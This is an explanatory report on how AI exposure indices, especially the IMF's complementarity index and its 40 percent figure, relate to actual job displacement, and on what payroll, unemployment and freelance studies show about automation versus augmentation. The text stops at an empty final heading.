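# AI exposure and job displacement: the IMF's complementarity index and Acemoglu's productivity estimate

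## What exposure measures count, and why that is not job loss

Economists use exposure measures to score how much artificial intelligence could affect the work of different occupations. The IMF, the OECD and the International Labour Organization all rely on these measures, and the public usually sees the results as a share of jobs or workers. In 2024, the IMF estimated that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide were exposed to AI. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of around 80 percent of US workers.

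People have read such shares as forecasts of job losses for more than a decade. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of computerization drew enormous media attention, as Gupta and Kumar (2026) recall in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*. Later work that looked at tasks instead of whole occupations put the high-risk share at 9 to 14 percent across OECD countries. Most of the newer AI scores are not meant to measure risk. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) state in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that exposure is not displacement, adoption or a wage forecast. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Exposure Scores* how that warning tends not to reach policymakers.

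Exposure is the extent to which people could apply AI to an occupation's tasks or abilities, whether it replaces the worker or assists them. Automation means that AI performs a task in place of a person. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still performs the task. Displacement means that people lose work because AI does tasks they used to do. A task can therefore be exposed, or even automated, without any worker losing their job.

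### How two widely used measures work

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the AI Occupational Exposure index, or AIOE, in 2021. Their raw material is O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks, abilities and working conditions of nearly 1,000 occupations. They took ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, and used crowd-sourced ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), the IMF economists whose *Labor Market Exposure to AI* builds on the index, give an example: the ability "oral comprehension" scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. Adding up all ten scores gives the ability's own exposure, A. The score for occupation i is then a weighted average over the abilities j:

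AIOE(i) = Σ A(j) × L(i,j) × I(i,j) ÷ Σ L(i,j) × I(i,j)

Here L is the ability's prevalence in the occupation and I is its importance there. An occupation scores high if the abilities it relies on most are the ones closest to what AI applications do.

The index ranks occupations by exposure, but Pizzinelli and colleagues caution that it cannot be used to count exposed workers, because the scale has no natural point at which exposure begins. It also doesn't measure what happens to workers. According to *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it measures exposure "without regard to whether AI substitutes for or complements human work". Lawyers and telemarketers get similar scores, and the IMF economists devised their complementarity score, θ, to distinguish such cases.

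Eloundou and colleagues started from tasks instead of abilities. They asked whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. Human raters answered mostly for the 2,087 broader work activities that O\*NET links to tasks, while an early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 task descriptions. A task falls into class E1 if the model alone would save that much time, E2 if the model would need additional software built on top of it to do so, and E0 if neither would save that much time.

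The three scores differ in how much weight E2 gets. α counts only E1, β adds half of E2, and ζ adds all of it. A job with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1, four E2 and four E0, scores 0.2 on α, 0.4 on β and 0.6 on ζ. (In the actual scores, tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation count double.) By the human ratings, 3 percent of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed under α, which covers the model alone, and up to 49 percent do under ζ, which gives future software full weight. The often-quoted 19 percent comes from β. Mouchel and colleagues, who re-rated the O\*NET tasks with seven newer models, conclude that no data can settle how much weight unbuilt software should get.

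Exposure scores also depend on the rater. Lund and colleagues report a replication by Yin and co-authors, who applied the same rubric with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure.

Even a perfectly stable score would not show who does the task afterwards. Writing a routine letter is rated E1 if a model can do it unaided, but also if a worker has to steer the model, check the letter and fix it, yet finishes in half the time. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing labor-augmenting from labor-displacing effects, and they add that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation.

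### From an exposed task to a lost job

Several things have to happen before an exposed task costs anyone a job, and at each point the outcome can go another way.

A firm gains from using AI only if the hours saved are worth more than the cost of software, integration, checking and mistakes, and economists have to estimate separately what share of exposed tasks meets that condition. Law and custom also affect adoption. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that their raters had trouble with tasks such as negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and with tasks where rules or norms call for human judgment. In the review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) fault exposure measures in general for leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast firms adopt AI. Measured use is still patchy. In data on work done with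 Anthropic's Claude, only 7.6 percent of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match showed enough use to register, although workers may be using other products for the rest.

Once a firm adopts an AI tool, the tool may take over a task or speed up the person doing it. Either way, it frees up time. The worker may spend that time on the remaining tasks, or the employer may combine two reduced jobs into one. The effect on wages and employment also depends on which tasks are automated, as Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, drawing on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software removes routine bookkeeping from an accounting clerk's day, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software instead removes the most expert task, more people can do the job, so employment can rise while wages fall.

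Outside the job, cheaper production may also bring in more customers, and new kinds of work may appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) provide the standard theory of these effects in *Automation and New Tasks*. They measure labor demand by the wage bill, which equals value added times labor's share of it. Automation moves tasks from labor to capital, which lowers labor's share. They call this the displacement effect. It applies to tasks, so a worker who loses one task to a machine may well keep the job. Automation also cuts costs and raises output, which increases demand for labor in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect).

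The sum can be positive or negative. Suppose an industry has value added of 100 and pays 60 of it to labor. If automation cuts labor's share to 55 percent and raises value added to 105, the wage bill falls to just under 58. If value added rises to 110 instead, the wage bill rises to 60.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that brilliant technologies threaten labor less than what they call "so-so technologies", which replace people but save little, such as automated customer service.

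Technology can also counteract displacement by creating new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as database design or computer security. This raises both output and labor's share, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call it the reinstatement effect. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement lowered US labor demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 percent. They did not observe these task changes directly but inferred them from changes in industries' labor shares that wages and capital costs could not explain, so the decline in new tasks is an interpretation that depends on their model.

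An economy can gain as many jobs as it loses while the people who lost theirs go months without work or end up in worse-paid jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most models compare the economy before and after a change and leave out the period in between, when displaced workers face unemployment and lack the skills that vacancies require.

### How demand can reverse the result

The step that readers of exposure figures most often miss is probably demand, and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Imagine an industry with 100 workers. AI cuts the hours needed for each unit of output by 30 percent. Wages and hours per worker stay the same, labor is the only cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price also falls by 30 percent. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, which says how strongly sales respond to price, and assume that it is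 constant. Sales grow by a factor of 0.7^(−e). Each unit needs 0.7 times the labor it did before, so employment becomes

100 × 0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 100 × 0.7^(1−e)

| Elasticity e | Output (before: 100) | Workers (before: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 84 |
| 1 | 143 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 171 | 120 |

The technology and any exposure score are the same in every row. The formula includes only hours per unit, not whether AI took over some tasks entirely or helped with all of them. Assistance can therefore cut jobs if customers do not want much more of the product, and automating some of a job's tasks can add jobs.

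These assumptions favor job growth, though. If labor makes up only half of costs and other costs per unit don't change, the price falls by 15 percent instead of 30. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls to 89 workers instead of growing to 120, and keeping it unchanged would require an elasticity of about 2.2. If firms keep part of the saving as profit, the required elasticity is even higher.

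The mechanism comes from the economist James Bessen. His *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) writes employment as L = D(p)/A, where D(p) is demand at price p and A is output per unit of labor, and shows that a rise in A adds jobs if the price elasticity of demand is above one and removes them if it is below one. Bessen applied the model to two centuries of American manufacturing. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. By the late twentieth century, people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further productivity gains reduced employment. Bessen's rough estimates put the elasticity for cotton at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. Steel went from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

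It is still an open question where legal advice, software or medical care would sit on such a curve today. Bessen's argument is also limited, because demand helps workers only while they still do some of the work. He found that this was usually so in the past. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he wrote before capable language models existed, and he limited the forecast to ten or twenty years because AI might later replace many more occupations completely.

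### Tasks that depend on one another

Most exposure indices take a weighted average of task scores, which treats the tasks in a job as independent. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that this overstates displacement when tasks depend on each other. The name comes from Michael Kremer's model in which one weak component ruins the whole product, as a failed O-ring seal did on the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them.

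Suppose a worker splits the day between two tasks and does each at a quality of 0.8. The output's value is the two qualities multiplied together, or 0.64. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, and the worker spends the whole day on the other and reaches 0.95, the value rises to 0.76. A linear index would rate this job as half exposed, even though the worker's remaining task has become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb show that labor income can rise in such cases. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once for automation to be worthwhile, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) reach a related result in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, where AI carries out runs of neighboring steps, so whether a firm hands over a given step depends partly on the steps around it.

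Dependence between tasks can hurt workers too. Gupta and Kumar argue that earlier measures assumed a person would stay on to coordinate whatever AI did not do. An AI agent that receives a goal, plans the steps and checks its own output also takes over the coordination. In their example, one reviewer catches the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents, and the firm has little reason to keep bookkeepers for the leftover tasks. They project that 93.2 percent of the 236 occupations they studied will pass their threshold for moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. That number rests on an adoption curve they chose and on a keyword search for tasks that need a human, so it is weak evidence about timing, but their objection to the earlier measures is serious. Bessen could note that paralegal employment grew alongside software that searches legal documents, but that software left the rest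 of the paralegal's work in place, while the agent Gupta and Kumar describe retrieves the cases, drafts the memo and checks the citations.

### Exposure as an early warning

Exposure scores are still useful because they narrow down which occupations could lose jobs to AI, though they don't predict which will. If AI can't do any of the work in an occupation, none of the steps above can begin there. Gans, who criticizes treating jobs as checklists, grants that exposure measures "tell us where to look".

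There is some evidence that exposure measures roughly identify the occupations where jobs are at risk. Lund and colleagues cite work by Dominski and Lee, who scored occupations against successive generations of AI and found that employment fell and unemployment rose in highly exposed occupations between early 2023 and early 2025. They also cite Frank and co-authors, who found that no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of several explained 29.8 percent of the variation across occupations. These findings are correlations, and because exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, shocks other than AI can affect them at the same time.

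## How the IMF built its complementarity index and the 40 percent figure

Pizzinelli and colleagues designed a score called potential complementarity, or θ, to separate occupations that have similar exposure scores, such as lawyers and telemarketers. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how likely an occupation is to keep a human in charge when people use AI in it. The IMF published θ in October 2023 and, three months later, combined it with the AIOE index in the note where it reported the 40 percent figure.

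### What goes into θ

Other economists had already separated automation from augmentation by looking at tasks. Pizzinelli and colleagues objected that it is hard to say which tasks AI can do unsupervised while the technology is still developing. They also thought that law, custom and the physical setting affect whether a person stays in charge. They therefore drew on O\*NET's little-used ratings of 57 "work contexts", which describe the conditions in which people do a job. They picked 11 of these, sorted them into five groups and added required training as a sixth component.

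| Component | What it averages | Why it might keep a person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking | People may still want a human to address a jury or explain a diagnosis |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for others' results; for others' health and safety | Someone has to be accountable |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work; physical closeness to others | AI would need advanced and costly machinery |
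| Criticality | Consequence of errors; freedom to make decisions; frequency of decisions | Society may insist on human judgment where mistakes are grave |
| Routine | Degree of automation (reversed); how unstructured the work is | Work without a fixed procedure is harder to hand over |
| Skills | Job zone, O\*NET's five-step scale of required education, training and experience | Long training leaves room to teach people to use AI |

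Each context has a rating from 0 to 100, and the economists multiply the job zone by 20 to put it on a similar scale. They average the contexts within each group, average the six groups and divide by 100 to get θ. For example, a hypothetical occupation might score 60 on communication, 50 on responsibility, 40 on physical conditions, 70 on criticality and 60 on routine, and belong to job zone 4, which counts as 80. The average is 60, so θ is 0.60.

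Among real occupations, hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest θ, at 0.31, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest, at 0.78. The median is 0.58.

### Adjusting exposure for complementarity

Pizzinelli and colleagues then use θ to mark down the exposure score:

C-AIOE(i) = AIOE(i) × (1 − (θ(i) − θmin))

Here θmin is 0.31, the lowest θ of any occupation. The least shielded occupation therefore keeps its full exposure score, and every other occupation's score is reduced according to how far its θ exceeds θmin. A high C-AIOE is meant to indicate a greater risk that AI will replace people in the occupation.

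The economists don't expect the discount to be permanent. As AI becomes more accurate and people come to trust it, societies may let it make diagnoses or drive vehicles without supervision. To allow for this, they add a weight w between 0 and 1:

C-AIOE(i) = AIOE(i) × (1 − w × (θ(i) − θmin))

With w at 1 the formula is the original one, and with w at 0 complementarity no longer counts. Suppose three occupations all had an exposure score of 1.0 and differed only in θ:

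| Occupation with this θ | θ | C-AIOE, w = 1 | C-AIOE, w = 0.5 | C-AIOE, w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand cutters and trimmers | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median occupation | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Oral surgeons | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Even at full weight, the adjustment lowers the most shielded occupation's exposure score by less than half, but it changes the ranking considerably. Scores fall a lot for lawyers and judges but only a little for telemarketers, because AI can easily take over much of telemarketers' work, such as describing products and recording customers' details. Managers are about as exposed as clerical workers before the adjustment and much less exposed after it. In the tenth of occupations with the highest unadjusted scores (AIOE), 86 percent of workers are in non-routine cognitive jobs, while in the tenth with the highest adjusted scores (C-AIOE),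 69 percent are in routine jobs.

There is no estimate of w. The economists tried 0.5 as an illustration, and one of their main findings depends on the choice. The gap in exposure between the two rich countries they studied (the United States and the United Kingdom) and Brazil, Colombia and South Africa almost disappears at full weight but remains substantial at half weight. They add that w could differ between countries and could rise if, for instance, AI proved unreliable or provoked a backlash.

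### Where "almost 40 percent" comes from

The 40 percent figure appeared in January 2024 in *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), which extended the analysis to most of the world. Its eight authors included all five economists who developed θ. *Gen-AI* classed an occupation as highly exposed if its AIOE, rather than its C-AIOE, was above the median, and split the highly exposed occupations by whether θ was above or below its own median. It then added up employment in each category, using International Labour Organization (ILO) data for 142 countries, although its annex lists only 125 for the breakdown below.

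| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | All highly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Worldwide, the total is about 40 percent. These figures are shares of workers, grouped by occupation, whether or not their employers use AI.

Rich countries have a larger share of exposed workers because more of their people work in offices. About 70 percent of British workers are in highly exposed occupations, compared with 26 percent in India, where many people farm. But among exposed jobs, the low-complementarity share is higher in poorer countries, at 69 percent in low-income countries, 60 percent in emerging markets and 55 percent in advanced economies. The share of all workers in exposed, low-complementarity occupations also varies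 widely among advanced economies, from 26 to 46 percent.

The weakness of the headline figure is that it counts jobs as exposed if their occupation scores above the median. About half of all occupations lie above the median however capable AI is, so "almost 40 percent of jobs are exposed" means that almost 40 percent of the world's workers are in the more exposed half of occupations. If AI improved so much that every occupation's score doubled, the median would double too, the same occupations would lie above it, and the figure would still be 40 percent. The figure can change only if workers move between occupations or if occupations change places in the ranking.

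A different cut-off would have produced a very different headline figure. Using US occupation codes, the 2023 paper reports that about 55 percent of workers are in occupations above the median AIOE, 26 percent are above the 75th percentile, and 7 percent are above the 90th. The index has no natural cut-off, and Pizzinelli and colleagues had advised against a headline count, writing that an absolute figure "would not be prudent at this stage". The 2024 note mentions that its measures and thresholds are relative, but its executive summary gives the 40 percent figure without that qualification.

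In October 2026, the IMF's managing director still wrote that "roughly 40 percent of jobs globally are exposed to AI", with about 60 percent in advanced economies, and linked the number to the 2024 note (Georgieva, 2026, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*). AI had improved greatly in the 33 months between the two publications, but a general improvement could not have raised a share calculated in this way.

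A ranking is better suited to comparing countries, which is what the IMF economists mainly wanted it for. But the comparison assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere and that AI could do them equally well everywhere. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tested the second assumption in *Global Automation Atlas*. They had a language model judge whether available technology could feasibly take over a non-trivial share of the labor for 18,797 tasks in 124 economies. In low-income countries, 43 percent of all task-country pairs counted as exposed by the US label but not by the local one, compared with 7 percent in high-income countries.

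These labels are a model's estimates, and they cover rule-based software and robots as well as AI. But they improved predictions of how sophisticated firms' technology was in 11 of the 12 countries that the researchers held back for testing, so they are probably informative. If so, the IMF's 26 percent figure for low-income countries overstates what AI could do there now.

### What θ measures

Economists usually call two inputs complements if more of one makes the other more productive, but none of the six components of θ measures this. Judges, for example, have a high θ because society is unlikely to let software issue rulings. Cazzaniga and colleagues describe the index as a degree of "shielding" from displacement. They then assume, without evidence from θ, that a worker who is both shielded and highly exposed will become more productive with AI. This may well be true of many lawyers and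 judges.

A shielded occupation can still lose jobs. If a lawyer has to sign every brief, the profession survives, but firms need fewer lawyers when demand for legal work grows less than output per lawyer. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that higher productivity could reduce demand for some highly complementary jobs. Both IMF papers warn that workers who can't use AI may lose out even where θ is high.

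The choice of contexts is also open to argument. Pizzinelli and colleagues say they relied on their own judgment. They included public speaking but not telephone conversations or dealing with external customers, and physical closeness to other people but not teamwork. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, shows that combining contexts can hide differences between them. Yu built a different index from 21 O\*NET work contexts, and its score for dull work combined repetition with restricted discretion. Exposure to language models had a stronger negative association with restricted discretion than with repetition, although Yu did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

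θ mixes more than that. Economists get much of their score from training, communication and unstructured work, while pilots get theirs from responsibility, physical conditions and the gravity of mistakes. These protections could fail at different times and for different reasons. Better robots would weaken the protection that comes from physical conditions, for example, and do nothing to the demand for a human in court.

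Required training is the most questionable component. One of the IMF's main findings is that educated workers are more exposed to AI but also better placed to benefit from it. In the United Kingdom, more than half of college graduates are in occupations with high exposure and high complementarity, compared with only 17 percent of workers who left education after middle school. Part of this finding is built into the index, because an occupation's θ rises with the education it requires. The invented occupation above had a θ of 0.60, but if it belonged to job zone 2 instead of 4, its θ would be 0.53, and it would move from the high-complementarity group to the low one. The finding that high earners have the most to gain is probably also partly built in, since jobs that require long training tend to pay more.

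As a check, the economists recalculated θ six times, leaving out one component each time. Only the omission of training changed the sign of θ's correlation with exposure. With all six components, the correlation is 0.17, so more exposed occupations are on average slightly better shielded. Without training, it is −0.21, and they are on average slightly worse shielded.

Pizzinelli and colleagues read their checks more favorably. They point out that without training only one broad group, professionals, would move far in the ranking by θ. That is correct, but professionals are nearly 30 percent of British workers and the group that much of the good news is about. They also found that two statistical factors account for only about 65 percent of the variation in the six components, which suggests that the components do measure different things. And they tried another formula, in which exposure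 shrinks exponentially as θ rises:

C-AIOE(i) = AIOE(i) × e^(−(θ(i) − θmin))

With exposure at 1.0, the median occupation then gets 0.76 instead of 0.73, and oral surgeons get 0.63 instead of 0.53. The comparison between countries changes little. The exact formula therefore seems to matter less than what goes into θ. None of these checks compares θ with what happened to workers, and in 2023 there was little to compare it with.

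### Other ways to divide and count exposed jobs

The ILO separates automation from augmentation without judging what society will permit. For its 2023 index, its economists had GPT-4 score how far AI could automate each task in an occupation. As Pizzinelli and colleagues describe the method, an occupation has high automation potential if its average task score is high and the scores vary little, and high augmentation potential if the average is low and the scores vary a lot. A job with three tasks scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 would lean toward automation, because little would be left for a person to do. One with scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would lean toward augmentation, because AI could do one task and the worker would still do the other two.

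The two methods can classify the same job differently. If AI could do nearly every task in an occupation but the law required a human to take responsibility, the ILO's method would classify it under automation, while the IMF's would raise its complementarity score because of the legal barrier. The ILO's approach doesn't require guessing how long such barriers will last, but it leaves them out even while they are in force.

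The ILO revised its index in 2025, adding a survey of workers and expert reviews to the AI's predictions. The new version sorts occupations into four levels of exposure to generative AI. Párraga Pérez reports in *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (2025) that about 25 percent of workers worldwide are in jobs with some exposure and 3.3 percent are in jobs at the highest level.

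The ILO's 25 percent and the IMF's 40 percent measure different things, so the gap between them is little evidence of whether the two institutions disagree about AI. The ILO scored what generative AI could do with particular tasks, while the IMF took the upper half of a ranking based on ten kinds of AI application. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) notes that researchers have no shared definition of exposure: some mean the risk of automation, others the potential for augmentation, and others any potential for change. The indices also give high scores to different occupations. Of those compared in the brief, the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which the IMF used, has the highest correlation with wages, at 0.54, against 0.28 for the ILO's 2023 index. Its strong tilt toward well-paid work may be one reason the IMF's figure for rich countries is so high.

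Garg and colleagues' labels give a different reason to doubt any two-way split. Their model labeled each exposed task by whether a technology would mainly replace workers, mainly assist them, or do both with neither clearly dominant. Roughly 45 to 55 percent of exposed tasks got the third label. Cutting θ at its median puts every exposed occupation on one side or the other, including those where neither effect clearly dominates.

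Studies also differ on where to draw the line between exposure and complementarity. Mouchel and colleagues gave their AI raters six facts about working conditions in each occupation, three of which the IMF also uses to calculate θ: face-to-face discussion, responsibility for others' health and safety, and the degree of automation. The IMF economists treat these three as reasons for a person to stay in charge of exposed work, while Mouchel and colleagues use them to judge whether the work is exposed at all. Their raters also received news and research passages and identified what takes up most of the time in each task. With all of these additions, the estimated number of US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million.

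Mouchel and colleagues then kept the cut-off at 0.5 and varied only the credit for tasks that AI could speed up with further software or image recognition. The count in their own index rose from 13.9 million workers with no credit to 48.7 million with full credit. The count based on the original ratings by Eloundou and colleagues rose from 5.5 million to 74.1 million.

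## Whether employment has followed the split between automation and augmentation

If the split matters for jobs, occupations where AI mostly takes over tasks should have lost more employment than equally exposed occupations where it mostly helps people. Most employment studies can't test this because they rank occupations by exposure alone. A few separate the two cases, using either records of how people use AI or the IMF's θ. Their results partly support the prediction, and the differences are clearest among workers in their early twenties.

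### Young workers in US payroll records

The best evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They published a first version in August 2025 and have since extended the data to June 2026.

Across all ages, they found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, as ranked by Eloundou and colleagues' β score. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown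 as much as in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025, the same gap was 15 percent.

To test the split, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic matches conversations with its model Claude to O\*NET tasks and labels them as automating the task, augmenting the person's work, or neither. The economists then estimated how employment growth varied with automating, augmenting and total use in one regression, which comes close to comparing equally exposed jobs. (They call augmenting use "complementary", but it is unrelated to θ.) The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more of each kind of use.

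| Age | Automating use | Augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Only three of these figures are statistically significant at the 5 percent level: the two for automating use among workers under 31, and the one for augmenting use at ages 41 to 49. With usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, the figure for ages 22 to 25 is −8.4 for automating use, and slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero for augmenting use. In this sample, automating use is associated with fewer jobs for young workers, while augmenting use is associated with small gains for older workers and no clear gain for young ones.

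The automation and augmentation labels describe how people use one company's product, and someone who hands a whole task to Claude may still have a job. The regression also leaves out education, which substantially changes the study's other results. Among young workers, employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 18 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points. In a larger set of firms, with data only since 2021, the same control reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer statistically significant.

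Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the written, standardized knowledge that universities teach. If so, controlling for education removes some of the effect they want to measure. They also find that exposed young workers fell behind in occupations with few graduates, so education can't be the whole explanation.

ADP's clients may also differ from the rest of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. Their results differ most for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed its population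 weights. The 19 percent figure is therefore probably too high for young American workers as a whole.

### The IMF's test of low-complementarity jobs

In January 2026, IMF economists tested their own classification in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They used online job postings to find when employers in different parts of the United States began to ask for new AI skills, then compared employment across local labor markets before and after the change.

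Five years after AI skills appeared, each additional percentage point of job postings asking for them was associated with 6.3 percent lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. The share of postings asking for AI skills in these occupations rose by 0.57 points, which gives the paper's main estimate of 3.6 percent lower employment. In occupations with high exposure and high complementarity, the economists found no significant effect, which fits the pattern predicted by the complementarity index, θ.

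However, the result is mostly about older technology. A paper from January 2026 can follow a local labor market for five years only if the skills appeared there by early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Low-exposure occupations also had 4 to 5 percent lower employment in the first and third years. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that job losses in exposed occupations may have spilled over into these occupations, but employers may also have started asking for AI skills in places where employment was weakening for other reasons. A statistically insignificant estimate for high-complementarity jobs doesn't establish that they were unharmed.

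In areas where more firms already used AI before the pandemic, vacancies grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in low-complementarity occupations than in equally exposed high-complementarity ones. A difference in adoption about as large as that between Boston and Portland, Oregon, was associated with 2.5 percent lower growth.

Studies of individual firms can make AI's effect on employment look more favorable. Jaumotte and colleagues cite French evidence that firms adopting AI tend to hire more workers of various kinds, but note that these firms may be taking business from competitors, whose job losses the comparison leaves out. A study of whole local labor markets includes both the hiring at adopting firms and the job losses at their competitors.

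In the IMF's newest figures, which Georgieva cited in October 2026, employer demand in Asia and the Pacific had fallen by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations, even as demand grew for workers who can use AI. Liu (2026) reports in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* that Divya Kirti, an economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, said employers still want people in these jobs but now look for workers who can do more with AI. If so, AI divides workers within an occupation, and a single θ for the whole occupation cannot capture that division. The 10 percent figure doesn't separate high from low complementarity, and it measures demand for new hires, so total employment may have changed much less. Georgieva saw no apparent impact on the job market so far.

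### Studies that found no such difference

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), first released in January and revised in October, challenges the idea that ChatGPT started the decline. It combines monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 with employment figures for 22 broad occupation groups in each state to estimate the probability that a worker in each group was claiming benefits.

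Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than workers in occupations such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Unemployment risk in the most exposed groups rose during 2022 and then leveled off after the release. If ChatGPT and its successors had been the main cause, the risk should have kept rising as more people used them.

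Frank and colleagues repeated the analysis with separate scores for automation and augmentation, also based on Claude conversations, and got similar results with both. This is only weak evidence that employment has not followed the split, because both scores depend on how often people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, so an occupation with heavy use tends to score high on both. Frank and colleagues used one score at a time, whereas the payroll study included both together and controlled for total use. Broad occupational groups also make any difference harder to detect, since a group such as "Office and administrative support" combines many jobs that AI could affect in different ways.

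Danish records have shown little effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, any effects were smaller than 1 percent. Frank and colleagues report that in a second round, published in July 2026, nearly everyone at workplaces that supported chatbots used them, still with no measurable effect on earnings.

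The Danish results are good evidence that people can use AI widely without their pay changing much. But they come from comparing users with non-users, so they can't show whether using AI to automate work had different effects from using it to augment work. Denmark's labor market also differs from America's, and following people who already have jobs is a poor way to detect a fall in hiring.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory measured occupations' "observed exposure" by combining what language models could do in theory with what people use Claude for, giving more weight to automated uses. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release.

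Massenkoff and McCrory found a 14 percent relative decline in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations, which they describe as barely significant. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of job starts three days after publication because it had swapped the labels of the most exposed and unexposed groups. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones or chosen other careers, and survey answers about job changes contain errors. Observed exposure also combines how much people use AI in an occupation with whether they use it for automation or for help, so a low score can mean that they hardly use it or that they use it mainly for help. The measure therefore can't isolate the effect of automation in equally exposed jobs.

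### Freelancers and call centers

Online freelancing offers a narrower test, because clients can stop buying one kind of work almost immediately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) cites a study of one platform where writing jobs fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other researchers found that demand for writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent.

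This fits the split between automation and augmentation, except that augmentation has not protected everyone. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for novices on freelance platforms also fell in work that AI complements. A client who needs an expert to direct an AI tool may no longer need a beginner to help.

The IMF's standard example of an exposed occupation with low complementarity is telemarketing, so under its classification call center employment should be among the first to fall. Customer support is one of the occupations where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found substantial declines in employment among the youngest workers.

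In customer support, AI can replace agents by answering customers directly or assist them by suggesting replies. Frank and colleagues note that experiments in customer support and other work found large productivity gains from such help, especially for less experienced workers. Many of the workers these tools help most are therefore probably in the age group whose employment has fallen. The payroll figures for this occupation don't show how employers were using AI.

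### If the first job disappears

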